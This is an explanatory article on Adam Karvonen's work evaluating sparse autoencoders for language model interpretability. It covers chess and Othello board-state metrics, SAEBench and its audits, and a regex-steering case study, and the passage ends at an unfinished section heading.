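# Adam Karvonen on the Usefulness and Limits of Sparse Autoencoders

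## Sparse autoencoders and the missing ground truth, to August 2024

Adam Karvonen is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He co-led SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He worked on SAE evaluation under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in the summer 2024 cohort of MATS, an AI safety research programme. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists him as independent.

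### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to take apart a language model's activations. An activation is the long list of numbers that the model produces for each token (a word or a piece of one) and passes from layer to layer. In GPT-3 the list has 12,288 entries. Single neurons rarely stand for single concepts. One neuron in a language model, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than there are numbers in the list, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Researchers train SAEs to find these directions.

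The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds an offset b and sets every negative result to zero (the function ReLU). The decoder multiplies the result, h, by a second matrix D and adds an offset c, which gives an approximate copy of x:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Each entry of h is a latent, and ideally a latent stands for one concept, with its column of D as that concept's direction. There are usually several times as many latents as entries in x, so without some constraint the SAE could simply pass x through unchanged. Training therefore minimises

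loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets.

Take an activation of only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an SAE with three latents whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Call them "France", "capital city" and "Paris". Let the encoder's rows be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets 0, 0 and −0.5. Multiplying out gives −1, −2 and 4.5, and ReLU turns this into h = (0, 0, 4.5). The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). That misses x by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25, and with λ = 1 the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. The first two latents could have rebuilt x exactly, with h = (3, 4, 0), but at a penalty of 7. "Paris" alone could also have done it exactly, with an activation of 5 and a loss of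 5. So the loss favours one active latent over two, and it also favours an activation that is slightly too small, which researchers call shrinkage. (It leaves "capital city" at zero on a token about a capital city, too, a side effect that later became a research subject of its own.)

Researchers usually judge an SAE by two figures. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and lower means sparser; the toy token has one. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's next-token prediction survives when the SAE's copy replaces the activation. Writing H for the prediction loss, it is

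(H with the copy − H with zeros) / (H originally − H with zeros)

where "with zeros" means that the researcher has blanked the activation out. If the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the copy and to 7.0 with zeros, loss recovered is 4.5/5.0, or 0.9.

A linear probe, an older and simpler tool, is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to read one concept from a model's activations. Karvonen (2024) argued in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that because a probe is so simple, its success should reflect what the model has computed and not the capacity of the probe. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that, unlike probes, they don't need a concept chosen in advance or labels for it. SAEs are also useful for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. When Anthropic added the decoder direction of one latent to the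 activations of its model Claude, Claude mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

The practical value of SAEs is a separate question, which depends on downstream tasks. These are tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. On such a task, an SAE has to beat a baseline, which is a simpler or standard method and very often a linear probe.

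### No list of true concepts

To check whether the latent called "Paris" matches a concept that the model really uses, researchers would need ground truth, an independent record of which concepts the model represents. Nobody has such a record for language models, because engineers don't design the concepts. They form during training, and the training text shows only which words follow which.

Ordinary language doesn't supply a good substitute for ground truth either. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen discussed an attempt by Anthropic to count how many elements of the periodic table had their own latents. He pointed out that the elements are a very small part of language, and that a search for the string "lead" cannot easily separate the metal from the verb. Abstract concepts that aren't tied to a particular word are even harder to identify. In *SynthSAEBench*,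 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) still call the lack of known true features a key challenge, and they generate synthetic data to get around it.

Karvonen had already raised the difficulty in an introductory guide to SAEs from June 2024. The training loss stands in for L0 and loss recovered, because L0 has no gradient to train on and computing loss recovered during training takes a lot of compute. Those two proxy metrics stand in for a person's judgment of whether the latents are interpretable, which in practice was a gut reaction to text that activated a latent. That judgment in turn stands in for the real aim, understanding how the model works.

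Any of these links can fail. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent, achieving perfect loss recovered with an L0 of 1 while explaining nothing. That case is extreme, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported synthetic experiments in which three common designs accounted for roughly 70% of the variance in the activations and recovered almost none of the true features. The guide also suggested that some important concepts may not be easy for people to interpret, in which case tuning SAEs for interpretability would miss them. Karvonen still thought SAEs were real progress and that their evaluation problems could be solved.

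### Chess and Othello as an answer key

One way to address the missing ground truth was to find a model whose concepts people could list. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen, Wright and seven colleagues (August 2024), used language models trained only on game transcripts. Dictionary learning is the older family of methods to which SAEs belong. Karvonen built the infrastructure for the game models and helped design the metrics, Benjamin Wright led the implementation of a new training method called p-annealing, and David Bau suggested the original idea.

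The chess model is a small GPT with eight layers, trained on 16 million human games from the site Lichess. Its input is a string of moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and doesn't show the board. The Othello model has the same architecture and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both models must work out the state of the board from the moves, since the chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time and there are far too many possible games to memorise. More direct evidence comes from Karvonen's earlier chess post, in which a linear probe on the eight-layer Lichess model classified 98.0% of squares correctly, compared with 70.8% for a probe on the same network with random weights. He also noted that researchers had used directions from such probes to intervene on the models successfully, which suggests that the models use this information. Still, he called it a reasonable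 assumption, not a guarantee, that the models track the board.

Given that assumption, facts about the board can serve as the known features. The authors defined a board state property as any yes-or-no fact that a program can check on a position, such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 such properties for chess, and two colours of disc make 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic properties, including checks, pins, forks, castling rights and the squares under threat.

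The first score, coverage, asks whether single latents match single properties. The authors treat each latent as a detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction t of its maximum, and they try values of t from 0 to 0.9. They grade each detector with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the property holds when the detector is on) and recall (how many of the property's occurrences the detector catches). For each property they keep the best F1 that any latent achieves, and coverage is the average of these best scores:

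coverage = average over properties g of [ max over latents i and thresholds t of F1(i, t; g) ]

Suppose a latent is active in 50 positions, 48 of which have a knight on f3, and the whole sample contains 80 positions with a knight there. Precision is 0.96, recall is 0.60, and F1 is about 0.74.

Board reconstruction makes fewer assumptions about how the information is arranged. On 1,000 games, the authors find every latent that detects some property with a precision of at least 0.95, whatever its recall, so the knight detector in the example would qualify. Then, on 1,000 fresh games, they predict that a piece stands on a square whenever any qualifying latent for that piece and square is on, and compute the F1 score of the predicted board against the real one. In his post, Karvonen motivated this approach by noting that chess experts remember realistic arrangements of pieces much better than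 random ones, so a model might also store patterns rather than single squares. An earlier search on Othello, which required both high precision and high recall, had found latents for only 33 of 192 square states.

His worked example is latent 172 of a chess SAE. When it is active at all, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. The chance of the bishop rises to 98% once the activation passes half its maximum, so the latent counts as high-precision for both pieces. A commenter on the post asked whether the latent might track a chess opening. The scores can't answer that, because they measure which pieces are on the board when a latent is active. Karvonen conceded that he and his co-authors had not measured how interpretable the latents were.

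The authors also left starting squares out of the reconstruction score. Early in a game most pieces still stand where they began, so much of the board can be inferred from the position in the transcript. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, where there is hardly any board information, scored 0.52 with starting squares included and 0.01 without them.

### What p-annealing changes

The new training method goes after the shrinkage in the toy example. The usual penalty charges for the size of each activation, when what researchers want to limit is the number of active latents. They cannot train on that number directly, so p-annealing approaches it by degrees. It replaces the penalty with

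λ Σ hᵢᵖ

and lowers p as training goes on. At p = 1 this is the ordinary penalty. As p nears 0, every active latent costs about the same whatever its size. In the toy example, raising "Paris" from 4.5 to its correct value of 5 adds 0.5 to the penalty at p = 1, but only about 0.03 at p = 0.2, where the authors stop.

Training starts with p at 1, which makes the optimisation problem easier, holds it there for a while and then lowers it linearly. It does not start at 0.2 because a low p makes the problem non-convex, and in early experiments training got stuck in poor solutions. Changing p also changes the overall size of the penalty, so the method keeps rescaling λ, using recent batches of activations, to hold the pressure towards sparsity roughly steady.

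On the games, SAEs with p-annealing consistently beat those with the standard penalty. They performed about as well as Gated SAEs, a Google DeepMind design that needs 50% more computation per pass. Coverage was comparable, although Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered.

### How the SAEs scored

The authors trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. The best scores on piece placement, with SAEs on randomly initialised networks as a control, were these:

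| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the SAEs pick up structure the models learned. The gap to the third row is harder to interpret. Karvonen and his coauthors took it to suggest that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. That may well be right, but the probes had labels for exactly the properties being tested, and the SAEs had none. Karvonen and his coauthors also warned that a different rule for reconstructing the board from the latents could give qualitatively different results. The scores are also for the best SAEs out of hundreds. A second table in the paper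 gives lower best scores for chess piece placement, 0.67 on reconstruction and 0.41 on coverage, which are hard to reconcile with the first table.

Scores vary widely between properties. The probe and the SAE both score 1.00 on "the player to move is in check". For an available en passant capture, the SAE scores 0.92 on reconstruction and the probe 0.96. The SAE scores only 0.20 on pins and 0.13 on forks, compared with 0.67 and 0.68 for the probe. The low probe scores on pins and forks may mean that the model does not represent them linearly, or perhaps at all, so the SAE's failure on them is weak evidence against it. Some high scores are also weak evidence that an SAE works well. For example, an SAE on a random network scores 0.95 on whether the player still has a queen, close to the 0.97 of an SAE on the trained network, because the answer correlates with surface facts such as the move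 number.

The best argument for the paper's metrics, coverage and board reconstruction, came from comparing dictionary sizes. SAEs with 8,192 latents should do better than SAEs with 4,096 because they have more capacity. L0 and loss recovered hardly separated the two sizes, but coverage and board reconstruction did. This supports Karvonen's complaint that the usual proxies can miss real differences, at least in a setting where people can name the right properties beforehand.

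### Limits of the method

People chose those properties, and Karvonen and his co-authors acknowledged that the list might omit concepts that matter to the model. They also said that the work does not directly address how the latents could be used. Writing for himself, Karvonen was more doubtful. He was unsure whether the metrics track a model's true features, "whatever that means", or what the highest attainable coverage is, since an SAE that copied the model's representations faithfully might score well below 1. He also warned that lessons from games might not carry over to language, and wanted to work on evaluations for language-model SAEs next.

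The lesson about p-annealing applied only partly to language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs on a language model, and p-annealing came sixth at reconstruction for L0 below 100, ahead of the standard SAE but behind the Gated one. Both metrics depend on a program that can check every property at every position, and *SAEBench* states that they "cannot be applied to language models".

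## SAEBench: measuring SAEs with many imperfect tests, December 2024 to 2026

SAEBench moved the evaluation of SAEs from games to language models. Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version in December 2024 and a full version, with a paper, in March 2025. Karvonen and Can Rager led the project, and Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda supervised it. About fifteen people jointly made the paper's claims, including David Chanin, who later published a critical audit of SAEBench.

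### The argument for many metrics

Most papers proposing a new SAE design argued for it by showing better reconstruction at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues consider that comparison "necessary but not sufficient". They again cite the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, and add that the pressure towards sparsity can itself distort what the latents represent. They argue that researchers should measure "properties that practitioners actually care about". They don't combine the results into a single score, because the metrics differ in scale and noise, and because someone who wants readable latents may need a different SAE from someone who wants accurate reconstruction.

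In the December announcement, Karvonen and colleagues had set a higher standard. They wanted researchers to judge SAEs by their performance on downstream tasks, which they called "a robust signal of usefulness". Few of the eight metrics are downstream tasks in the strict sense. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is one, but most of the others measure how neatly an SAE separates concepts, which matters only if someone then uses those concepts.

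Five of the metrics need only a short description:

- Loss recovered is the usual reconstruction score.
- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then predict from the description which new texts will activate it.
- Unlearning forces latents related to dangerous biology to negative values, and checks that the model gets worse at those questions but not at others.
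- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can edit one fact alone, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most relevant to one category, such as dentists, and measures how much more accuracy that category's probe loses than the probes for other categories.

The remaining three are feature absorption, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR).

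### Absorption, sparse probing and SCR

The toy SAE that left its "capital city" latent inactive on a token about Paris showed feature absorption. Because Paris is always a capital, the SAE can build the general concept into the "Paris" direction and turn "capital city" off, which reduces the sparsity penalty. The "capital city" latent then fails to activate on some capitals, even though its label suggests it activates on all of them.

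SAEBench measures absorption with a concept that has certain answers, the first letter of a token. For each letter, the evaluation trains a linear probe on the model's activations and treats the probe's direction as the model's own representation of, say, "starts with S". It then looks for the latent that best predicts the letter. It adds further latents if each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, since an SAE may split a concept between several latents. On new tokens that the probe classifies correctly, it measures how much these main latents contribute along the probe's direction (M) and how much other latents contribute (A). Where the main latents fall short of what the activation contains and others make up for it, the token's score is

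absorption = A / (A + M)

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the token "short" and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3, absorption on that token is 3/4. The SAE's score is the average over all the tokens that the probe got right, including zeros for tokens with no absorption. The score uses the probe as ground truth, so a poor probe makes the score unreliable.

Sparse probing tests whether one latent or a few can identify a human-chosen concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a nurse. For each task, the evaluation averages every latent's activation over each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a classifier on those k averages alone and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. The main results use k = 1.

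SCR comes from SHIFT, a method by Marks and others in which a person reads through the latents that influence a classifier and switches off the irrelevant ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into an automatic metric, and introduced TPP in the same paper. One of their datasets is Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for occupation and gender. They train a probe to tell professors from nurses, but only on male professors and female nurses, so that the probe learns a mixture of profession and gender. Next they rank the latents by their effect on a second probe, which detects gender. A latent ranks high if its decoder direction points along that probe's direction and if it is much more active for one gender than for the other. They set the top latents to zero and test the first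 probe on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the biased probe gets 65% of the balanced set right, removal raises this to 80%, and a probe trained on balanced data gets 95%, then removal has closed half the gap between the two probes, and SCR is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5.

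The first version also had a language model judge whether each latent concerned gender. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, so SAEBench dropped the judge. The biased probe relied mostly on gender in the small model Pythia-70M, as intended, but mostly on profession in Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers had to remove profession to improve the detection of gender. The probe's training settings also mattered, and with large batches it hardly picked up gender.

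### What 200 SAEs showed

For the March version, the team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: standard ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka. Each design came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six sparsity levels, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M. All the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order.

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using nested parts of its dictionary. For example, an SAE with 32,768 latents might use the first 2,048, then the first 8,192, then all of them. This discourages absorption because the innermost part has to work without the latents outside it. If "capital city" is in the innermost part and "Paris" is not, "capital city" has to stay active to help reconstruct a Paris activation.

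Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although the accompanying web page calls them only "near best" on sparse probing. But they reconstructed somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. This is the paper's best evidence for its central claim, because anyone comparing the designs on reconstruction alone would have passed over the one that separated concepts best. P-annealing is a smaller example, as it consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption despite its weaker reconstruction. Karvonen also co-authored the 2025 paper on Matryoshka SAEs, with Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and Nanda.

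The lead holds at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200 and often disappears above that. It is clearest in the largest dictionaries. On Pythia-160M there is no lead on SCR, and the paper suggests that this smaller model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work.

For most designs other than Matryoshka SAEs, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but worsened absorption and generally lowered SCR scores. Matryoshka SAEs mostly held steady or improved. SAEBench favours the explanation that larger dictionaries break general concepts into fragments. The fall in SCR scores could also arise because the test switches off a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but most designs still got worse with size when that number was varied from 5 to 500. Every size was trained on the same amount of data,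 however, and longer training might change the results for the larger dictionaries.

No level of sparsity was best on every metric. Low L0 improved interpretability, while high L0 reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP. SAEBench recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

One finding reversed between the two releases. In December, ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs, and the announcement cited this as an example of the unnoticed harm done by pursuing better reconstruction. For the March release, the team trained its ReLU SAEs with a better recipe, and they showed the most absorption of any design. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents, which never activate. This is plausible because a dead latent cannot absorb anything. If so, the earlier ReLU SAEs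 scored well because they were poorly trained, and the absorption score alone was not enough to detect this.

SAEBench lists several limits of its metrics. Those that depend on labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of any SAE's latents. Sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range, so they hardly distinguish the SAE designs. Only one existing unlearning test was usable with Gemma-2-2B, because the model lacked the knowledge that the others require. The metrics may also miss insights that researchers get from studying latents by hand.

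The most consequential limit is that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged in a sentence added to the paper's introduction to its metrics between March and June 2025. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method that the team trained as an upper reference point scored 0.87, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later reported about 0.72 for a BatchTopK SAE on the same model. SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against one another, so even the top-ranked SAE may be a worse choice for a task than another method.

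### Random networks and random directions

A metric of how well an SAE finds a model's concepts should give low scores when there are no concepts to find. The team tested this on Pythia-1B, training one set of SAEs on the finished model and another on the same network with random weights. The SAEs trained on the finished model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly better on automated interpretability, and worse on TPP.

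Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into the TPP result, because probes on the random network start from lower accuracy and the metric was meant for comparing SAEs on one model. Their caution is fair, but these reasons don't fully explain the result. A probe that starts lower has less accuracy to lose, which should lower TPP, though a weak probe may also be easier to break. Either way, a high TPP score alone is poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

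*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) first cast doubt on reconstruction with synthetic experiments. It then tested SAEs on a real language model, leaving the model unchanged and randomising parts of the SAE. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the encoder. Another fixes the encoder's directions and trains the rest. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. With BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the paper reports that such baselines come close to full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

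Those headline figures are less damaging to SAEs than they sound. The close match comes mostly from the soft-frozen version, where a decoder direction at the cosine limit of 0.8 can still take 36% of its squared length from training, and the encoder is unconstrained. The fully frozen versions do clearly worse on RAVEL, at about 0.6. On sparse probing, the frozen decoder sometimes matches full training, but sparse probing doesn't use the decoder. The frozen encoder is a better control there, and it scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE. SAEBench had reported the same 0.65 for probing raw entries of the activation without an SAE.

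Even so, a gap of 0.05 between a trained encoder and a random one is uncomfortably small for a metric meant to detect learned concepts. The paper presents its findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. It did not test absorption, SCR or TPP.

### The Bias in Bios objection

SCR did well when the team compared trained and random networks, but its data raise a separate doubt, because gender in a biography is mostly a matter of words such as "she" and "Mr". In an appendix to the 2024 concept-erasure paper, the biased probe on Pythia-70M identified professions with 59% accuracy. Removing gender latents throughout the model raised this to 88%. Removing only those at the embedding, where the model looks up a fixed vector for each token before using any context, raised it to 86%.

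Critics who repeated the test in 2025 showed that it can be passed without an SAE. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts, trained an ordinary probe on what was left and scored 93.7% on balanced data. An SAE whose latents only tracked individual words would therefore pass. The critics, who thank Karvonen, Rager and Marks for feedback, object to the dataset, not to SHIFT. They would rather researchers tried to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as doing what a person wants and doing what only looks good to that person.

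The objection weakens the case for SCR but does not refute it. Half of SAEBench's SCR tasks use Amazon reviews, where the SAE must separate a product's category from the reviewer's opinion of it. Deleting a short list of words would probably not achieve that, and the researchers could not use Pythia-70M because probes on it were too poor at recognising the category. But these concepts, too, are very different from those a safety team would need to separate.

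### Chanin's audit

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), by a SAEBench co-author, is the most thorough test of the benchmark. Chanin examined six metrics, including sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets rather than the original five. He ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. He also tracked the scores of four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Finally, he scored 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features and checked whether the SAEs that recovered those features best also scored best.

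The table gives some of the results. The second column shows the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each scored once, that is unlikely to be due to chance. The third shows a rank correlation, where 1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in exactly the right order and 0 means it is uninformative.

| Metric | Smallest reliable gap | Correlation with recovery of true features | Score during training |
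|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | 0.70 | rises |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 | falls for two of the four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 | falls for all four |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.039 | −0.03 | rises |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 | falls for all four |

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong. With 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the test SAE's average score was only 0.025, less than the gap needed to tell two SAEs apart. The SAEBench paper reports its main results with 20 latents, but TPP has the same problem there. By the same calculation, the needed gap is about 0.06, while the average score is 0.045.

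The evidence on SCR is more mixed. Its worst results come at 500 latents, a setting where the SAEBench paper had already reported that its patterns break down. With 10 latents, SCR tracked the true features about as well as sparse probing did. With 20, its reliable gap is about 0.03 on a score of 0.26. The SAEBench paper puts the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR and absorption at 30 to 40%, so random variation in scoring is unlikely to explain that lead. But Chanin also built a perfect SAE out of the true features, and SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones, which makes SCR a poor target for anyone trying to improve SAEs. On one variant of the synthetic data, the correlation also fell from 0.65 to −0.10.

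The falling scores can be reconciled with the 2024 paper, in which Karvonen and colleagues checked that SCR and TPP rise with training. The 2024 runs stopped at 200 million tokens, and SCR had reached 85% of its final value after the first 20 million. Chanin measured the trend from 100 million tokens onwards, in runs more than seven times as long. The earlier check would have revealed a metric that didn't respond to training, but not one that rose quickly and then slowly fell. Karvonen and colleagues had also advised that both metrics should "only be treated as additional evidence" within a broader set of tests.

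The audit also shows a drawback of dropping SCR. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that every latent pointed in the wrong direction, scores on both forms of sparse probing and on automated interpretability barely changed, while SCR fell from 0.21 to zero and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Sae-probes was the most reliable metric in the audit, but it doesn't measure whether an SAE's directions are useful for changing a model, which matters to anyone who wants to steer with an SAE.

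The audit weakens SAEBench's findings more when the SAEs being compared are similar. When the SAEs differed a lot, as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs do, the metrics ranked them in broadly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.44. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, the average correlation was 0.08, and on several metrics a different variant scored best with each of three training seeds. Most SAE research consists of small changes like these. Chanin did not test absorption, because it measures one particular fault rather than an SAE's overall quality, so the audit does not challenge the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on that metric.

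## Do SAEs beat simpler methods? One success and the negative results, December 2024 to March 2025

In December 2024, the month of SAEBench's beta release, Karvonen also published a case in which SAEs appeared to beat the alternatives on a task that Benchify, a start-up, needed done. Benchify had a language model write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find faults. The model kept using regular expressions (regexes), a compact notation for patterns in text. Benchify found that tests were much more likely to be free of false alarms when the model used ordinary string functions instead, even if those tests covered less.

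Asking the model to avoid regexes did not work well, because its prompt was already long and it began to neglect other instructions when Benchify changed the wording. Benchify gave up on this, and also on having a second model rewrite the answers. Karvonen spotted the problem and worked on it with Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin. The result was Tilde Research's *Sieve*, subtitled "SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task".

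### Steering only when a latent fires

The team used SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and trained others on code for Llama models. The example in their published code takes an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 71, on layer 8 of a small Gemma model. They picked out latents that activate when the model uses a regex. After that most of the SAE is unnecessary, because the program needs only the chosen latent's row of the encoder, its offset and its decoder direction d. If the latent is inactive on a token, the activation x goes through unchanged. If it is active, the program steers. One way to do this is to subtract the part of x that lies along d (taking d to have length 1):

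x′ = x − (x·d)d

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), then x·d is 3 and the new activation is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along d. The model then continues from this activation, with the regex direction removed. A prompt is present on every input, and a fixed steering vector shifts every activation. Conditional steering leaves most tokens unchanged, so it should do less damage if the latent is a good detector.

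The team compared this with several other steering methods. One applied the SAE direction whether or not the latent was active. Another, contrastive activation addition, derives a steering vector from the difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour. A third used directions from linear probes. The last two need labelled examples, which the team put together themselves.

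A stronger intervention can remove more regexes but may also make the model worse at other tasks, so the team ran each method at a range of strengths. They had a language model grade the generated code, and they checked for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Tilde Research reports "Pareto dominance" for the SAE methods, meaning that no baseline offered a better trade-off at any strength. Each evaluation used 200 generations, which is enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. For example, a measured regex rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

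### The baseline they had not tried

Sam Marks, who had supervised SAEBench with Nanda, wrote that if the result was true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild". He was less sure why it had worked. Marks had long argued that interpretability would be useful where something structural prevents people from collecting good labelled data, and regexes did not look like such a case to him. Collecting the data seemed "tricky and annoying", but he guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic examples could train a probe that beat the SAE. He gave about a 30% chance that the authors had just been unlucky with their probe data. Even so, he thought an SAE that spared people this work would be worth having.

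Marks was more surprised that steering had given finer control than prompting. He guessed that the advantage would disappear as larger models got better at following long instructions.

A commenter then asked whether one could detect regexes in the output and have the model try again, which is called rejection sampling. Another worked out when this would take a lot of computation. If a model breaks one rule in 10% of its attempts, it needs 1/0.9, or 1.11, attempts on average to produce an acceptable answer. An intervention that cuts the failure rate to 1% lowers this only to 1.01. With twenty such rules and independent failures, the average is 1/0.9²⁰ = 8.2 attempts without the intervention and 1/0.99²⁰ = 1.2 with it. So steering could save a lot of computation for a company with many rules that its model keeps breaking. But Benchify's prompt apparently worked well enough for everything except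 regexes, so retrying would take little extra computation unless the model used regexes in far more than 10% of its attempts. Steering against twenty behaviours at once might also do more damage than steering against one.

In his reply, collected in *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*, Karvonen called rejection sampling "a strong baseline that we hadn't considered" and suspected it would perform well. But he added that the model would probably have to redo whole blocks of code, because by the time it writes a line with a regex, it may already have skipped the imports that another solution needs.

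Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind had suggested something similar at the start of December. He proposed checking the output about every 100 tokens, rewinding if a regex had appeared, and inserting a code comment telling the model not to use one. Pai objected that resampling took a lot of compute and that it was hard to place the comment usefully. He also said that repeating the instruction just before generation hadn't helped, though he called this very circumstantial evidence. Another commenter doubted that resampling needed so much compute, since a system that stores its earlier computations can resume from the rewound point with little extra work. Nobody in the discussion reported running the comparison.

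In another reply, Karvonen said that the method had not gone into production because Benchify was busy with parts of its software unrelated to machine learning. His team had built the demonstration on a standard research library for simplicity. *Sieve* is evidence that an SAE can beat several reasonable methods on a real company's problem, but only weak evidence that the company needed one, since a program can recognise a regex in finished code without looking inside the model. Karvonen seems to have seen this, as he said the team was now looking for tasks where string matching can't measure success.

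### Probes under difficult conditions

*Sieve* looked at one concept in detail. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs helped across many concepts, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets that later became sae-probes. Like Karvonen, Kantamneni and colleagues started from the lack of a ground truth for judging SAEs. They reasoned that if an SAE beat existing methods on a downstream task, that would be another kind of evidence that it had found something real.

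They deliberately chose four conditions that make probing hard: few labelled examples, one rare class, some wrong labels, and covariate shift, where the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. An ordinary probe can combine thousands of numbers in any proportion, so with poor data it can easily learn a coincidental pattern in the sample. A classifier that uses only a few SAE latents has less freedom, and if the latents represent real concepts, it should be more likely to find the right one.

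Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolbox of methods improves results. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose a method from the toolbox, then compared test set performance with and without SAE probes among the options. Simply counting the datasets on which an SAE probe wins would be misleading, because anyone who tries enough probes will get some wins by luck. SAE probes did win on some individual datasets, but adding them to the toolbox gave no consistent improvement.

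Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had earlier reported a more hopeful result from a two-week research sprint under Nanda. In the title of that write-up, they asked what SAE probing was good for and answered "Absolutely something!" They later added a note that their results were "substantially more negative". Ordinary logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, had worked just as well even on the case studies that had excited them most.

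The same thing happened with probes that read a whole text. SAE probes improved when they took each latent's maximum or average over all the tokens, and they could then beat a linear probe that reads a single token. But only the SAE probes had access to the rest of the text. Most of their advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and Engels built a logistic regression probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The SAE's lead in *Sieve* also depended on which alternatives the researchers included.

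Bad labels may be an exception. In their review of the paper, researchers at Google DeepMind noted that SAE probes had an advantage when the labels were highly corrupted, and perhaps when there was little data. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that CoLA, a standard dataset, has so many wrong labels that a single latent predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the official labels did.

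### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

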